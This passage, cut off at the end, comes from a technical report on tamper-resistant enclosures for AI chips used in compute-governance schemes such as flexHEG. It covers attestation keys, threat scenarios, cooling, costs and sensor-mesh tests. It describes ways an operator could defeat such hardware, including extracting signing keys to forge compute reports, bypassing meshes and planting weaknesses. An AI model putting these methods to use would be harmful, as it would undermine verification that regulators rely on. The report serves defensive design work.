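# Tamper-resistant enclosures for AI accelerators when the operator has physical access

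## Governance hardware and the operator who owns it

Governance hardware is equipment in a data center that reports or limits what AI chips do, on behalf of someone other than the operator, the company or state that runs the chips. Because the operator can open the machines, several proposals put the equipment inside a protective enclosure. Its reports can be trusted only to the extent that the enclosure resists tampering by the operator, who owns it.

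Suppose a company has agreed with its government not to train any model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the level above which a 2023 executive order required US developers to report a model. A small processor beside each AI chip counts the operations and sends the government a signed total. The company owns the building and the chips, and it employs the technicians who open the machines. If it wants to exceed the limit, it can try to make the processors report fewer operations than the chips performed.

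The most developed design for such a device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which would seal an AI chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that checks compliance with agreed rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose it mainly for agreements between rival states. A human inspector could also check compliance with a training limit but would see much secret work, and Petrie and colleagues doubt that the major powers would all trust any one inspector with that access.

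### Accelerators, keys and signed reports

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google TPU, together with its memory and circuit board. The boards slide into trays, and the trays into racks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 accelerators, with four to a tray alongside ordinary processors and network cards. Large training runs spread over many such racks, and parts fail often, so opening the machines is routine work. Meta's 54-day run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, had 466 interruptions, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones.

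An official who receives a total from one of the counters needs to know that it came from a genuine device and that nobody has altered the device's program. Both assurances depend on a private key, a secret number that the device uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. An attestation is a signed statement about what a device is and what it is running.

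Nvidia's H100 already produces signed reports of its firmware and configuration. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses on each chip, keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces how the chip then produces a report and how a verifier checks it. As the chip starts up, it combines its fused secret with digital fingerprints of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs the reports. A verifier requests a report, including a fresh random number in the request so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. It gets back 64 records, each with a fingerprint of a piece of firmware or configuration. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signature back to Nvidia, checks that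 Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the fingerprints with a list of correct values.

The part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware is its root of trust, and every later assurance depends on it. The verifier sees only a valid signature and some expected numbers, never the chip itself. Someone who extracts the key from the chip can copy it to an ordinary computer and sign any statement in the chip's name. For this reason, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the copying of a private key among the main dangers of tampering. The company in the example could disconnect its counters, run the chips as it liked, and use a laptop to send the government a modest total every day. Revoking the certificate would stop this, but someone would first have to discover the forgery, which is difficult because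 a forged report looks the same as an honest one.

Besides key theft, Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to cheat: altering a chip so that its operation counter resets, secretly wiring together clusters that are supposed to be separate, and exploiting firmware bugs. An enclosure does little to prevent the last, since an attacker can exploit firmware bugs without opening it.

### When the operator is the attacker

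Nertney describes physical security in an ordinary data center as restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks. The operator runs all of these to protect itself and its customers.

Confidential computing somewhat reduces how much customers must trust the operator. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected processor mode meant to hide computation even from the machine's administrator and to attest to what is running. A hospital could process patient records on a rented cloud GPU without the cloud company's staff being able to read them. Nvidia brought the feature to GPUs with the H100 and, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*, now also supports it on its Blackwell and Rubin platforms.

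Nvidia designed the H100's protection to withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, such as a listening device on the connection between processor and GPU. Nertney puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Gu and colleagues also exclude them, giving the example of opening the chip's package to probe the wiring inside, and note that such work is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud business, since a provider would gain little from dissecting GPUs to read a customer's data and could lose its business if caught. But it still relies on an assumption about how people will behave. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) notes that today's TEEs require trust that those with physical access will not attack.

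Governance hardware cannot rely on the operator to keep attackers away from it. O'Gara and colleagues write that when a device monitors its own user, "the users themselves could be attackers." The operator's vetted technicians would then be working for the attacker, and the operator could take a tray to a laboratory and keep it there for months. The risk of ruining a chip would do little to deter an owner of 100,000, who could wreck dozens while learning the technique. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, would build on commercial security features, but it says their makers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand. Petrie and Aarne think TEE-backed software might be enough for domestic regulation, where a large effort to defeat it would be hard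 to hide, but probably not against a sophisticated operator with unrestricted access.

Designers can build an enclosure either to reveal tampering or to respond to it. Opening a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a mark that an inspector can recognize afterwards and the attacker cannot easily repair, but the enclosure does not stop the attacker. A tamper-responsive enclosure contains sensors that detect an intrusion as it happens and a mechanism that then erases the keys or disables the chip. Some proposals use the term "tamper-proof", which O'Gara and colleagues define as impossible to tamper with given the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. By that definition, an enclosure could be tamper-proof against a company but not against a state.

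Much depends on whether the adversary minds getting caught. "Adversary" here means anyone trying to defeat the mechanism, including an otherwise respectable company that wants to avoid a rule. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt adversary, such as a state that openly leaves a treaty, does not mind being detected. CNAS makes the same distinction between "covertly" and "openly" adversarial settings and adds a milder one, in which attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.

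### Four threat scenarios

Petrie and Aarne work through four situations in which someone might attack a flexHEG device.

| Scenario | Who attacks | Does the prospect of detection deter them? | Accelerators they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI company | Yes | Thousands, to hide a large training run |
| Treaty verification | A state that wants to appear compliant | Yes | Thousands, to hide a large training run |
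| Treaty enforcement | A state, perhaps one that has openly broken the treaty | Not after an open break | Thousands to millions |
| Protection of model weights | Outside spies or rogue employees | Not reliably | One |

The two extremes in the last column come from Petrie and Aarne. Stealing sensitive data might require compromising a single device, while escaping a licensing scheme might require modifying thousands or millions. The figure for a hidden training run follows from the size of the run. By Petrie and Aarne's numbers, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second, so one chip would need some 1,600 years to reach 10^26 operations, and finishing in three months would take about 6,500 chips. Real training runs use chips well below full capacity, which raises the number, and newer chips are faster, which lowers it, but in either case the operator would have to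 defeat a great many enclosures.

The more chips an operator alters, the more likely an inspector is to catch it. If a fraction *f* of the chips has been altered, and the inspector examines *n* at random and recognizes an altered one with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − *pf*)^*n*. If an operator has altered 6,500 of its 100,000 accelerators, an inspector who examines 100 and never misses a broken seal has about a 99.9 percent chance of finding an altered one. If only one chip has been altered, the chance is one in a thousand. The quality of the seals also matters, because an inspector who recognizes only a tenth of the altered chips, of those examined, would catch the operator with 6,500 of them only about half the time.

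**Domestic oversight.** A company also needs secrecy, because any employee might turn whistleblower. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect an attempt to involve only a few trusted people, and they expect physical tampering to be either very hard to spot or confined to a few devices that the company could plausibly report as lost. A company may prefer exploiting a firmware bug that looks like an accident to drilling into the hardware. Petrie and Aarne also cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in modifying cars to pass tests, which shows that corporate conspiracies can involve more people.

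A state that secretly cheats on a treaty verified with these enclosures can draw on hundreds of specialists, since its security services already do covert work. It may also have helped to design the enclosure, because neither side would trust a device that only the other had built. That would give it an opportunity to plant a weakness, such as a vulnerability to one particular kind of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne concede that such flaws may be very difficult to rule out. This seems to me their most awkward point for tamper evidence, because a planted weakness might let the state that planted it get in without leaving a mark. The remaining constraint on that state is outside pressure from random inspections and foreign intelligence.

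In treaty enforcement, the devices both report on the chips and stop them from breaking the rules. A state that leaves the treaty will want to disable those restrictions, and it can openly assign thousands of experts to the task. The first successful break may be slow and expensive, but the state can then make the procedure routine and repeat it across its stock of chips. The number of chips it can unlock depends on how often the procedure succeeds, how much equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes, which later estimates try to quantify.

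Enclosures can also protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the operator is usually defending them against outsiders or its own staff. That changes if a developer places its model on machines that another state controls, one of the uses Petrie and colleagues suggest for flexHEG. The host then has physical access and a strong motive, and it needs to open only one enclosure, so random inspection is of little help.

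A large number of chips also offers no protection if the chips share a secret. Petrie and Aarne discuss a scheme in which a tampered chip can no longer decrypt the firmware it needs to run. An attacker who got one unencrypted copy of that firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

### Verifying the past and binding the future

Petrie and Aarne conclude from these cases that tamper evidence is enough to verify what accelerators have already done, provided that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Guaranteeing what accelerators will do, they argue, also requires the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get around the rules or extract the keys.

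If an inspector finds broken seals in the example data center, the government stops believing the company's totals and can punish it, so a company that foresees this has reason to leave the seals alone. CNAS likewise thinks tamper evidence could suffice where occasional physical inspections are possible. However, this protection depends on the inspection schedule and lapses if the inspectors lose access. The risk of discovery also does not deter a state that has announced its departure from a treaty.

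Erasing a chip's keys would not stop a state that has left the treaty from using the chip either. The chip could no longer sign reports, but the state has no more reports to send, and the chip can still compute. A binding limit on future use therefore calls for destroying the chip's ability to work. For protecting model weights, the important response is erasure, as long as it finishes before the thief has read anything.

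Tamper response probably needs a battery and a self-destruct mechanism, so Petrie and Aarne expect it to take longer to develop than a seal. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips.

Treaties of this kind are still proposals, but export controls are already in force. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought in more than 450,000 of them in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some security mechanism on exported chips. The committee version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would accept software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits, so it does not require an enclosure. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September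 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, favors checking a chip's location by timing signals between the chip and trusted servers, backed by physical inspections, though it finds serious shortcomings in the method. A timed signal locates only the machine that holds the chip's key. A smuggler who had extracted the key could leave a cheap computer responding from the approved address and move the chip to a country where no American inspector would check its seal.

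## Design studies of an enclosed accelerator

FlexHEG began as a plan by David Dalrymple, a researcher at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), for AI chips that would enforce agreed rules by themselves, whoever owned them. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), lists two essential requirements. First, nobody should be able to bypass the rules, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without making the chip permanently inoperable. Second, policymakers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Since each chip would check compliance locally, governments would not need to keep a register of chips, track their location or use human inspectors.

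The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) contains the first full design. Each accelerator would share an enclosure with its memory and a separate processor. If battery-powered sensors detected a breach, the device would erase its keys and blow many microscopic fuses on the accelerator. Manufacturers had used secure enclosures to protect cryptographic processors for more than 20 years, and Petrie and colleagues thought these could probably be adapted to GPUs. They did not know whether a state could defeat the best enclosures, or how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

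In a 2025 overview commissioned by ARIA, Petrie and colleagues conclude that key parts of the original vision are probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect what its user intends to do with a result, so the authorities would need some information about how people use the chips. They also find it implausible that anyone could justify complete trust in the tamper protection before it had been widely used. Early devices would therefore need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the devices and where they are, although the memo had promised to eliminate both.

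A companion volume on international agreements, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers both agreements that the devices would only verify and "ruleset-based" ones that they would also enforce. Dalrymple's own definition, in *flexHEG* (2025), is stricter and lists the requirements a device must meet to be called a flexHEG. The paper also divides the question of feasibility into six smaller problems, not all of which had been completely solved.

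### What each part needs from the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to check that an accelerator complies with the rules, with a design small and simple enough to publish in full. The accelerator could in principle check itself, but its design is a trade secret and far too complicated for a rival state to audit. The guarantee processor would need some computing power to catch an accelerator that reports one calculation and performs another. Petrie and Aarne suggest about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, enough to repeat the work of one of that chip's 192 computing units and compare the answers.

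The processor could take measurements from the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters or power consumption. The enclosure has to protect the wires that carry these measurements. If a power sensor sat outside the enclosure, the operator could replace its signal with a recording from an idle chip, and the processor would put a valid signature on a false report. The processor's private key and clock also have to be inside.

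No enclosure protects against whoever made the processor. Auditors could look for backdoors by comparing scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design. Designers could also use three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer, although that might give one bad processor more opportunity for sabotage. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, think rivals would find it difficult to jointly trust any single component. They cite a survey of ways to check chip design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Nobody can patch a flaw in the silicon after deployment, so they avoid the problem by using a verification device that sits outside the accelerators and needs no jointly trusted processor.

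A guarantee processor that only takes measurements depends on the accelerator's reports being accurate. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design adds an "interlock", a component through which all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. The processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box and stop forbidden work by withholding data. This works only if nothing can reach the accelerator by another route, so the enclosure has to cover the whole path between the interlock and the accelerator.

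An interlock also has to keep up with the traffic. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory and up to 900 with neighboring accelerators over NVLink, Nvidia's local connection, but about 128 over the route toward the wider network. The interlock is therefore easiest to put at the network end, and Petrie and Aarne favor the network interface controller, the card that connects a machine to the rest of the data center. But in an NVL72, the traffic among the rack's 72 accelerators travels over NVLink and never reaches the controller. The controller could still read the accelerators' memory directly, but a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify those readings because they pass through several other components.

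**Encrypted links.** The operator controls the cables between enclosures. Before a job starts, the operator would declare which devices will communicate. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices it will send data to, either in its own memory or through an outside governance system that can also refuse permission. It then generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each approved recipient, and uses the key to encrypt the data it sends. An undeclared device never receives a key, so the operator cannot enlarge the cluster by plugging in more cables.

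Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes 75 operations per byte. At that rate, encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use about 3 percent of the chip's computing capacity (900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)). Encrypting its memory traffic would use about 11 percent, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure. Nvidia has since built much of this encryption into a commercial product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and the NVLink connections. A guarantee processor would still need control of the key exchange, because it would use it to identify which machines are working together.

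To save work, each device would use the same session key for all its recipients. An operator who broke into one enclosure would therefore get the keys of every device that sends data to it, and could read or forge those devices' messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices occasionally sign a digest of their past traffic with their private keys, which would expose forgeries but do nothing about eavesdropping.

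The same links would carry the operation count needed for a limit such as 10^26 operations. Each interlock keeps a list of the devices whose work has contributed to the data it holds, with the highest count it has seen for each, and sends the list with the data. The recipient merges that list with its own. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With the list, A counts its own 2,000 only once and reports the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million devices would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes accelerators normally exchange.

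An operator could also try to bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data. Auditors could vouch for incoming data, or the devices could delay it. If every run had to stop at 10^26 operations and outside data had to wait three months, an operator who kept restarting would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27.

The counting method makes each enclosure more important. An operator with the key to a single device could pass a half-trained model through it, discard the list and present the model to the rest of the cluster as the product of a trivial calculation. Transferring a one-terabyte model would take ten seconds over a link of 100 gigabytes a second. One broken enclosure might therefore be enough to make a large run look like several small ones, unless auditors asked what each small run had produced. If every chip kept its own count instead, the operator would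 have to falsify thousands of counters to hide a large run.

**Updates.** The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware. The processor stores the public keys of *n* parties and accepts new firmware only if at least *k* of them have signed it. If five states agreed to require four signatures, no state could impose a rule alone, but any two (*n* − *k* + 1) could block a change, including the repair of a security flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small adjustments than for a new version of the whole system.

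An operator might not want to install a stricter rule. Devices could therefore require a new license every few months, each specifying the oldest firmware version still allowed. With three-month licenses, the operator could delay a new rule by up to three months. For this to work, the enclosure must protect the clock and the stored list of signatories. It must also keep attackers away from the chip's power supply, because a well-timed disturbance during startup can make a poorly protected chip accept unsigned firmware.

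Withholding licenses would let the signatories shut down someone else's chips, so the designers considered a permanent fallback, such as a simple limit on cluster size, to which any device could revert. But nobody could fix a security flaw in the fallback without the operator's cooperation. Petrie and colleagues also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. The tamper sensors need power even in shipping and storage. The memo suggests that loss of power could itself trigger the response. An attacker would then gain nothing by draining the battery, but a battery failure could destroy a working accelerator.

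### Where to draw the boundary

The enclosure could surround a chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack or a whole building. A chip-scale enclosure has the smallest attack surface. Petrie and Aarne expect tampering with the logic inside it to require advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire circuits at nanometer scale. However, the manufacturer would probably have to build the enclosure into the chip's design, and all data leaving the chip would need encryption.

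Larger enclosures are quicker to introduce because designers do not have to tailor them as closely to each accelerator, especially if they match the standard dimensions of a tray or rack. But they also have more surface where an attacker could find a flaw, and one breach exposes everything inside. The design in the interim report therefore encloses each accelerator separately. GPUs also fail often, and separate enclosures would let technicians swap a faulty unit as they do now.

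Meta's training of Llama 3 gives a rough idea of how much repair a larger enclosure would need. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators. It classes 419 of them as unexpected and attributes about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. That is about 327 hardware faults, or 2,200 a year. At that rate, about 0.14 faults per accelerator per year, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have about ten faults a year.

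Technicians would probably open the rack less often than that. An interruption is any stop in the training job, and a restart or reset can clear many faults without a repair. Meta's count also includes problems with network switches and cables, some of which would lie outside the enclosure. If the rack contained spare accelerators, the operator could leave a failed one in place. Ten is therefore an upper bound for hardware that fails at the rate of Meta's H100s in 2024. Newer liquid-cooled racks could be more or less reliable. Petrie and Aarne name maintenance frequency as one of the main uncertainties in fitting flexHEG to real data centers.

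If nobody could open an NVL72 rack for four years and every fault permanently disabled an accelerator, the rack would lose about 31 of its 72 accelerators. If only one fault in ten did so, it would lose about four, and a few spares would cover them. Spares suit the NVL72 because its accelerators all connect through central switches. They suit Google's TPUs less well, because those are wired in a grid and a single dead device disrupts the routing around it.

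| Boundary | Accelerators exposed by one breach | Attack surface | Ease of fitting | Repair, with faults per year at Llama 3's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | Smallest | Manufacturer must probably design it in | Replace the chip or its board (0.14) |
| Board | 1 or 2 | Adds connectors and cooling | Needs a version for each board design | Swap the board (0.14 to 0.28) |
| Tray | 4 | Adds processors and network cards | Can follow standard tray dimensions | Swap the tray (0.6) |
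| Rack | 72 | Adds doors, pipes and many cables | Can follow standard rack dimensions | Open it or rely on spares (10) |
| Building with 100,000 accelerators | 100,000 | Every entrance and everyone who works inside | Builds on existing site security | Supervise repairs inside (14,000) |

A building of that size would have about 38 faults a day, so inspectors could not treat each repair as a special event. If the trays were sealed, technicians could send a faulty one unopened to a repair shop that both sides supervise. This seems a reasonable compromise, since each repair takes only four accelerators out of service and nobody breaks a seal inside the data center. But the tray would be away from the inspected site, perhaps for weeks, and an operator might use a genuine repair as cover for tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore want repair procedures to be part of the enclosure project. They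 also suggest putting one enclosure inside another, because an outer box makes it harder to bring laboratory equipment close to the chip.

### Getting the heat out

Cryptographic processors produce much less heat than AI accelerators. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure wall could run between the chip and its cooler, so that the heat passes through the wall, or it could surround both.

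The temperature difference across a flat wall is Δ*T* = *qL*/*k*, where *q* is the heat flow per unit area, *L* is the wall's thickness and *k* is the material's thermal conductivity. In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues considered a copper wall 2 centimeters thick on an 820-square-millimeter chip giving off 700 watts, roughly the figures for an H100. The difference is about 42°C. If the outside of the copper stayed at 20°C, the chip would reach 62°C, which is acceptable for a GPU. A B200 spreads its 1,200 watts over two pieces of silicon, each about that size, so copper could work there too, although imperfect contact between the layers would add to the difference.

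Copper alone does not detect an intrusion. Many tamper sensors consist of fine wires in a plastic film, but such a film cannot cover the hot side of the chip because it conducts heat too poorly. By the same formula, a film only 0.1 millimeters thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per meter per degree (typical of plastics), would require a temperature difference of more than 400°C across it. A sensor there would need to be extremely thin or use a material that conducts heat far better.

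If the enclosure also surrounds the cooler, the heat needs another way out. Air cooling needs openings, through which someone could insert a probe. Petrie and Aarne propose filling them with metallized foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could measure the foam's particular shape and detect any change to it. Engineers would need to test whether fans could push enough air through the foam.

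Pipes could carry liquid coolant through the enclosure wall, perhaps with a porous barrier inside them. Alternatively, the liquid could circulate in a closed loop within the enclosure and pass its heat to a second circuit through an exchanger at the wall. The closed loop looks more secure because no pipe runs from the outside to the chip, but the exchanger for a tray of four B200s would have to transfer nearly 5 kilowatts. Any pump or joint inside the enclosure could also fail where a technician couldn't reach it.

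The interim report also warns that a GPU's high temperatures could change the calibration of the tamper sensors. Sensors set to tolerate large swings might miss a real intrusion, while a stricter setting would cause more false alarms. Petrie and colleagues wanted thermal calculations for specific designs and thorough testing of the false-alarm rate before anyone chose an enclosure.

### New chips, retrofits and firmware

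FlexHEG could be built into new accelerators or added to existing ones. Building it in gives the best security, because signals that stay on a chip are much harder to alter than signals on a circuit board. Making the guarantee processor part of the accelerator's own silicon also prevents smugglers from diverting accelerators from the factory before the processor is attached.

This route is slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it might take one to four years to add the changes to all leading accelerator designs. Using data from Epoch AI, a research institute, they expect the previous generation of chips to remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Chips with flexHEG would therefore displace those without it 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer started work. This would take longer if the stock of computing power grew more slowly, because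 older chips would stay relevant for longer.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) takes integration further with a design that puts thousands of independent "security blocks" in each accelerator. Each block checks that a license is authentic and uses a fresh random number to prevent reuse of an old license. Altering a single component would not unlock the chip, so the design depends less on an enclosure. It serves only part of flexHEG's purpose, because an off-switch controls whether a chip may run but does not record what the chip has computed.

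Retrofitting could reach chips already in use, including those in countries that cannot buy the newest models. A guarantee processor might plug into a spare slot in an NVL72 tray or replace the network controller. Amazon already uses its own controllers in its NVL72 systems, so substitution is technically possible. But large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption around these parts, and Petrie and Aarne expect a change to be costly. An added processor would also be easier to separate from the accelerator than a built-in one. The retrofit therefore needs an enclosure that keeps the two together, and the installers need some assurance that the accelerators reached them unaltered.

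Firmware is faster to change than hardware. A new version could make existing accelerators stop working unless they receive a periodic license, which a regulator could issue only after seeing evidence of compliance. The chip designer would have to cooperate, because accelerators with secure startup reject firmware that the designer hasn't signed. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm what the firmware did on a proprietary chip, and the firmware would have only the chip's existing protection against physical attack. Software running in a trusted execution environment is even easier to introduce and could produce a credible record of a job, but it cannot prevent the developer from running other software instead.

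Petrie and colleagues expect the first systems to combine these methods. A custom network controller might act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, alongside existing confidential-computing features. Locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras would provide physical protection. If the sensors detected unauthorized access, the server could erase its memory and the code it needs to start up. In a policy paper for the Institute for Progress (IFP), Nora Ammann and Dalrymple argue that hardware-based verification could also make it feasible to export AI chips more widely while controlling how buyers use them. That would give governments a reason to pay for the early work before any treaty exists.

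### Costs, schedule and prototypes

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2 percent in typical circumstances, 5 percent if regulations require the equipment and 20 percent with high-level support. For a $10 billion data center, these increases would be $100 million to $200 million, $500 million and $2 billion. Using 3 percent of computing power for encryption would alone exceed the lowest allowance if the operator counted it as a cost, although dedicated circuits could reduce that share. The interim report gave no estimate for the enclosure itself. According to the report, there was no major reason to expect a high cost per unit, but this would depend on the design.

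The 2025 roadmap is for an outside research effort of $10 million to $100 million, with four projects:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2 to 10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2 to 4 to study existing parts, 10 to 40 for a new design |
| Record of each accelerator's computations | About 24 |
| Automatic compliance checks | 4 for basic checks, 10 or more for advanced ones |

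The enclosure accounts for about a twentieth of the work on the low estimates and a ninth on the high ones, although the other three projects all rely on it. Its share is small because Petrie and Aarne aim only to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to provide minimal tamper evidence within one to three years. If a good tamper-responsive design emerged, they would make it a separate project, and they think governments with access to classified research might be better placed to judge its feasibility. Their estimates are therefore a poor guide to the work needed for an enclosure that could stop a state.

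They wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because after 2030 developers may still rely on data centers built during the current boom. By their own estimates, this would be difficult. They expected retrofits or firmware updates to take two to four years if integration proved straightforward, so a project that began when they published in April 2025 would deliver between April 2027 and April 2029. Even if Nvidia had begun an integrated version that month, older chips would have remained useful for frontier work until about the end of 2028 at the earliest, and possibly until 2033.

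The first prototypes focused on monitoring. The 2024 memo set a goal of compelling demonstrations by the end of 2025. At about the same time, the interim report's team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The team did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. Such devices can help researchers find out what a guarantee processor can detect about a job, but not whether an operator could get past an enclosure.

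TamperSec is a company working on secure enclosures for AI hardware. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, the company's Jonathan Happel, posting as jonathan h, describes a product that prevents nanometer-scale changes to AI chips and so stops attackers from stealing models or disabling governance hardware. TamperSec was evidently still developing its hardware at that point, since it was looking for an electronic engineer to design and prototype sensor layers and other tamper-detection elements, as well as an embedded-systems engineer and a business developer. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues listed TamperSec's enclosures and flexHEG among proposed solutions for verifying how operators use AI chips.

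Encrypted links are further along than the other parts of the original design, since Nvidia has announced them for a whole rack. Seals and cameras could also be added to existing machines by the end of 2027 if data-center owners agreed. Large-scale use of a tamper-responsive enclosure by then seems unlikely, because its developers would have about a year to solve the cooling and repair problems, test the design against attacks, and persuade chipmakers or cloud companies to install it.

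## Laboratory tests of enclosures that detect intrusion

Published tests show that sensors can detect a hole or needle less than a millimeter wide. Most of the tests used a single circuit board, but two studies put radio sensors inside whole computers. None of the tests involved an AI accelerator, which is much hotter than a cryptographic module and needs coolant and cables to pass through its enclosure.

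### Conductive meshes

The most common sensor is a mesh of fine conductive tracks in the enclosure wall. The tracks wind back and forth so closely that drilling through the wall is likely to cut one. A circuit inside the enclosure keeps measuring the tracks' electrical resistance and erases the keys if a track breaks.

The width of the tracks determines the smallest hole that the mesh is certain to detect. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues (2019) calculate that if the tracks on one layer cover the gaps on another, a drill twice as wide as a track will always cut one. If the gaps are uncovered and as wide as the tracks, the drill must be three times as wide as a track to be certain of cutting one. Tracks and gaps of 0.1 millimeters therefore guarantee detection of a 0.3-millimeter hole. Immler and colleagues knew of no commercial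 mesh that did better, and one HP module they examined had tracks 1 millimeter wide.

They argue that a single 0.3-millimeter hole is of little use to an attacker, because a drill that thin reaches only about 4.5 millimeters deep and the shaft of a typical probing needle is wider than the hole. They also dismiss laser drilling, because it makes cone-shaped holes that widen toward the surface. In a later study from Munich, *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) think lasers can, however, make holes a few hundredths of a millimeter wide. They rely on other defenses to stop these, such as a thicker casing and a hard resin filling.

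Measuring resistance is a fairly crude check, because an attacker who knows the resistance of a track may be able to substitute a matching component without the circuit detecting the change. Capacitance, the ability of two nearby conductors to store charge, is harder to imitate because it depends on both the tracks and whatever is near them, and the differences that matter are tiny. In the mesh that Immler and colleagues built, readings typically vary by about 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10^-15 farads), while even a state-of-the-art probe adds more than 20 femtofarads when it touches a track.

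Another method sends a fast electrical pulse along the track and records the echoes. A disturbance anywhere on the track changes the echo from that point. Götte and Scheuermann (2026) built an inexpensive circuit that does this, described in *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*. According to Hackaday's *Tamper Detection With Time-Domain Reflectometry* (2026), the circuit could detect an oscilloscope probe touching the track and tell apart two copies of the same mesh. Getting past it would take great skill and some custom equipment. The circuit also picked up temperature changes, which would be a problem beside a chip that heats and cools with every job.

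All these circuits need power from the day the factory arms them, and the module loses its keys if the battery runs out. According to Immler and colleagues, manufacturers typically send such modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat, cold or vibration could set off a false alarm. The battery-backed circuits are also simple, to save energy. Immler and colleagues cite a 2018 review, in which Obermaier and Immler took apart two commercial modules, to suggest that tampering with tracks on the circuit board alone could defeat the older designs.

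### Enclosures that contain their own key

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret key from small manufacturing differences that nobody can copy. If the enclosure wall is the PUF, drilling through it changes the measurements and destroys the key, even if the power was off at the time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest exploring PUFs for AI hardware to avoid the complication of batteries.

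Immler and colleagues built a cover from a flexible printed circuit 14 centimeters square and about a quarter of a millimeter thick. It has two layers of 16 electrodes each, which cross in 256 places. Each crossing has a capacitance of roughly 50,000 femtofarads, which varies slightly from one crossing to the next because etching leaves the copper uneven. The circuit compares the crossings in pairs and gets 128 differences, each at most about 132 femtofarads in either direction, or about a quarter of one percent of a crossing's capacitance.

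The readings are never exactly the same twice, and a key with one wrong digit is useless. The device therefore needs a way to get the same key from slightly different readings. Garb and colleagues use a method called fuzzy commitment:

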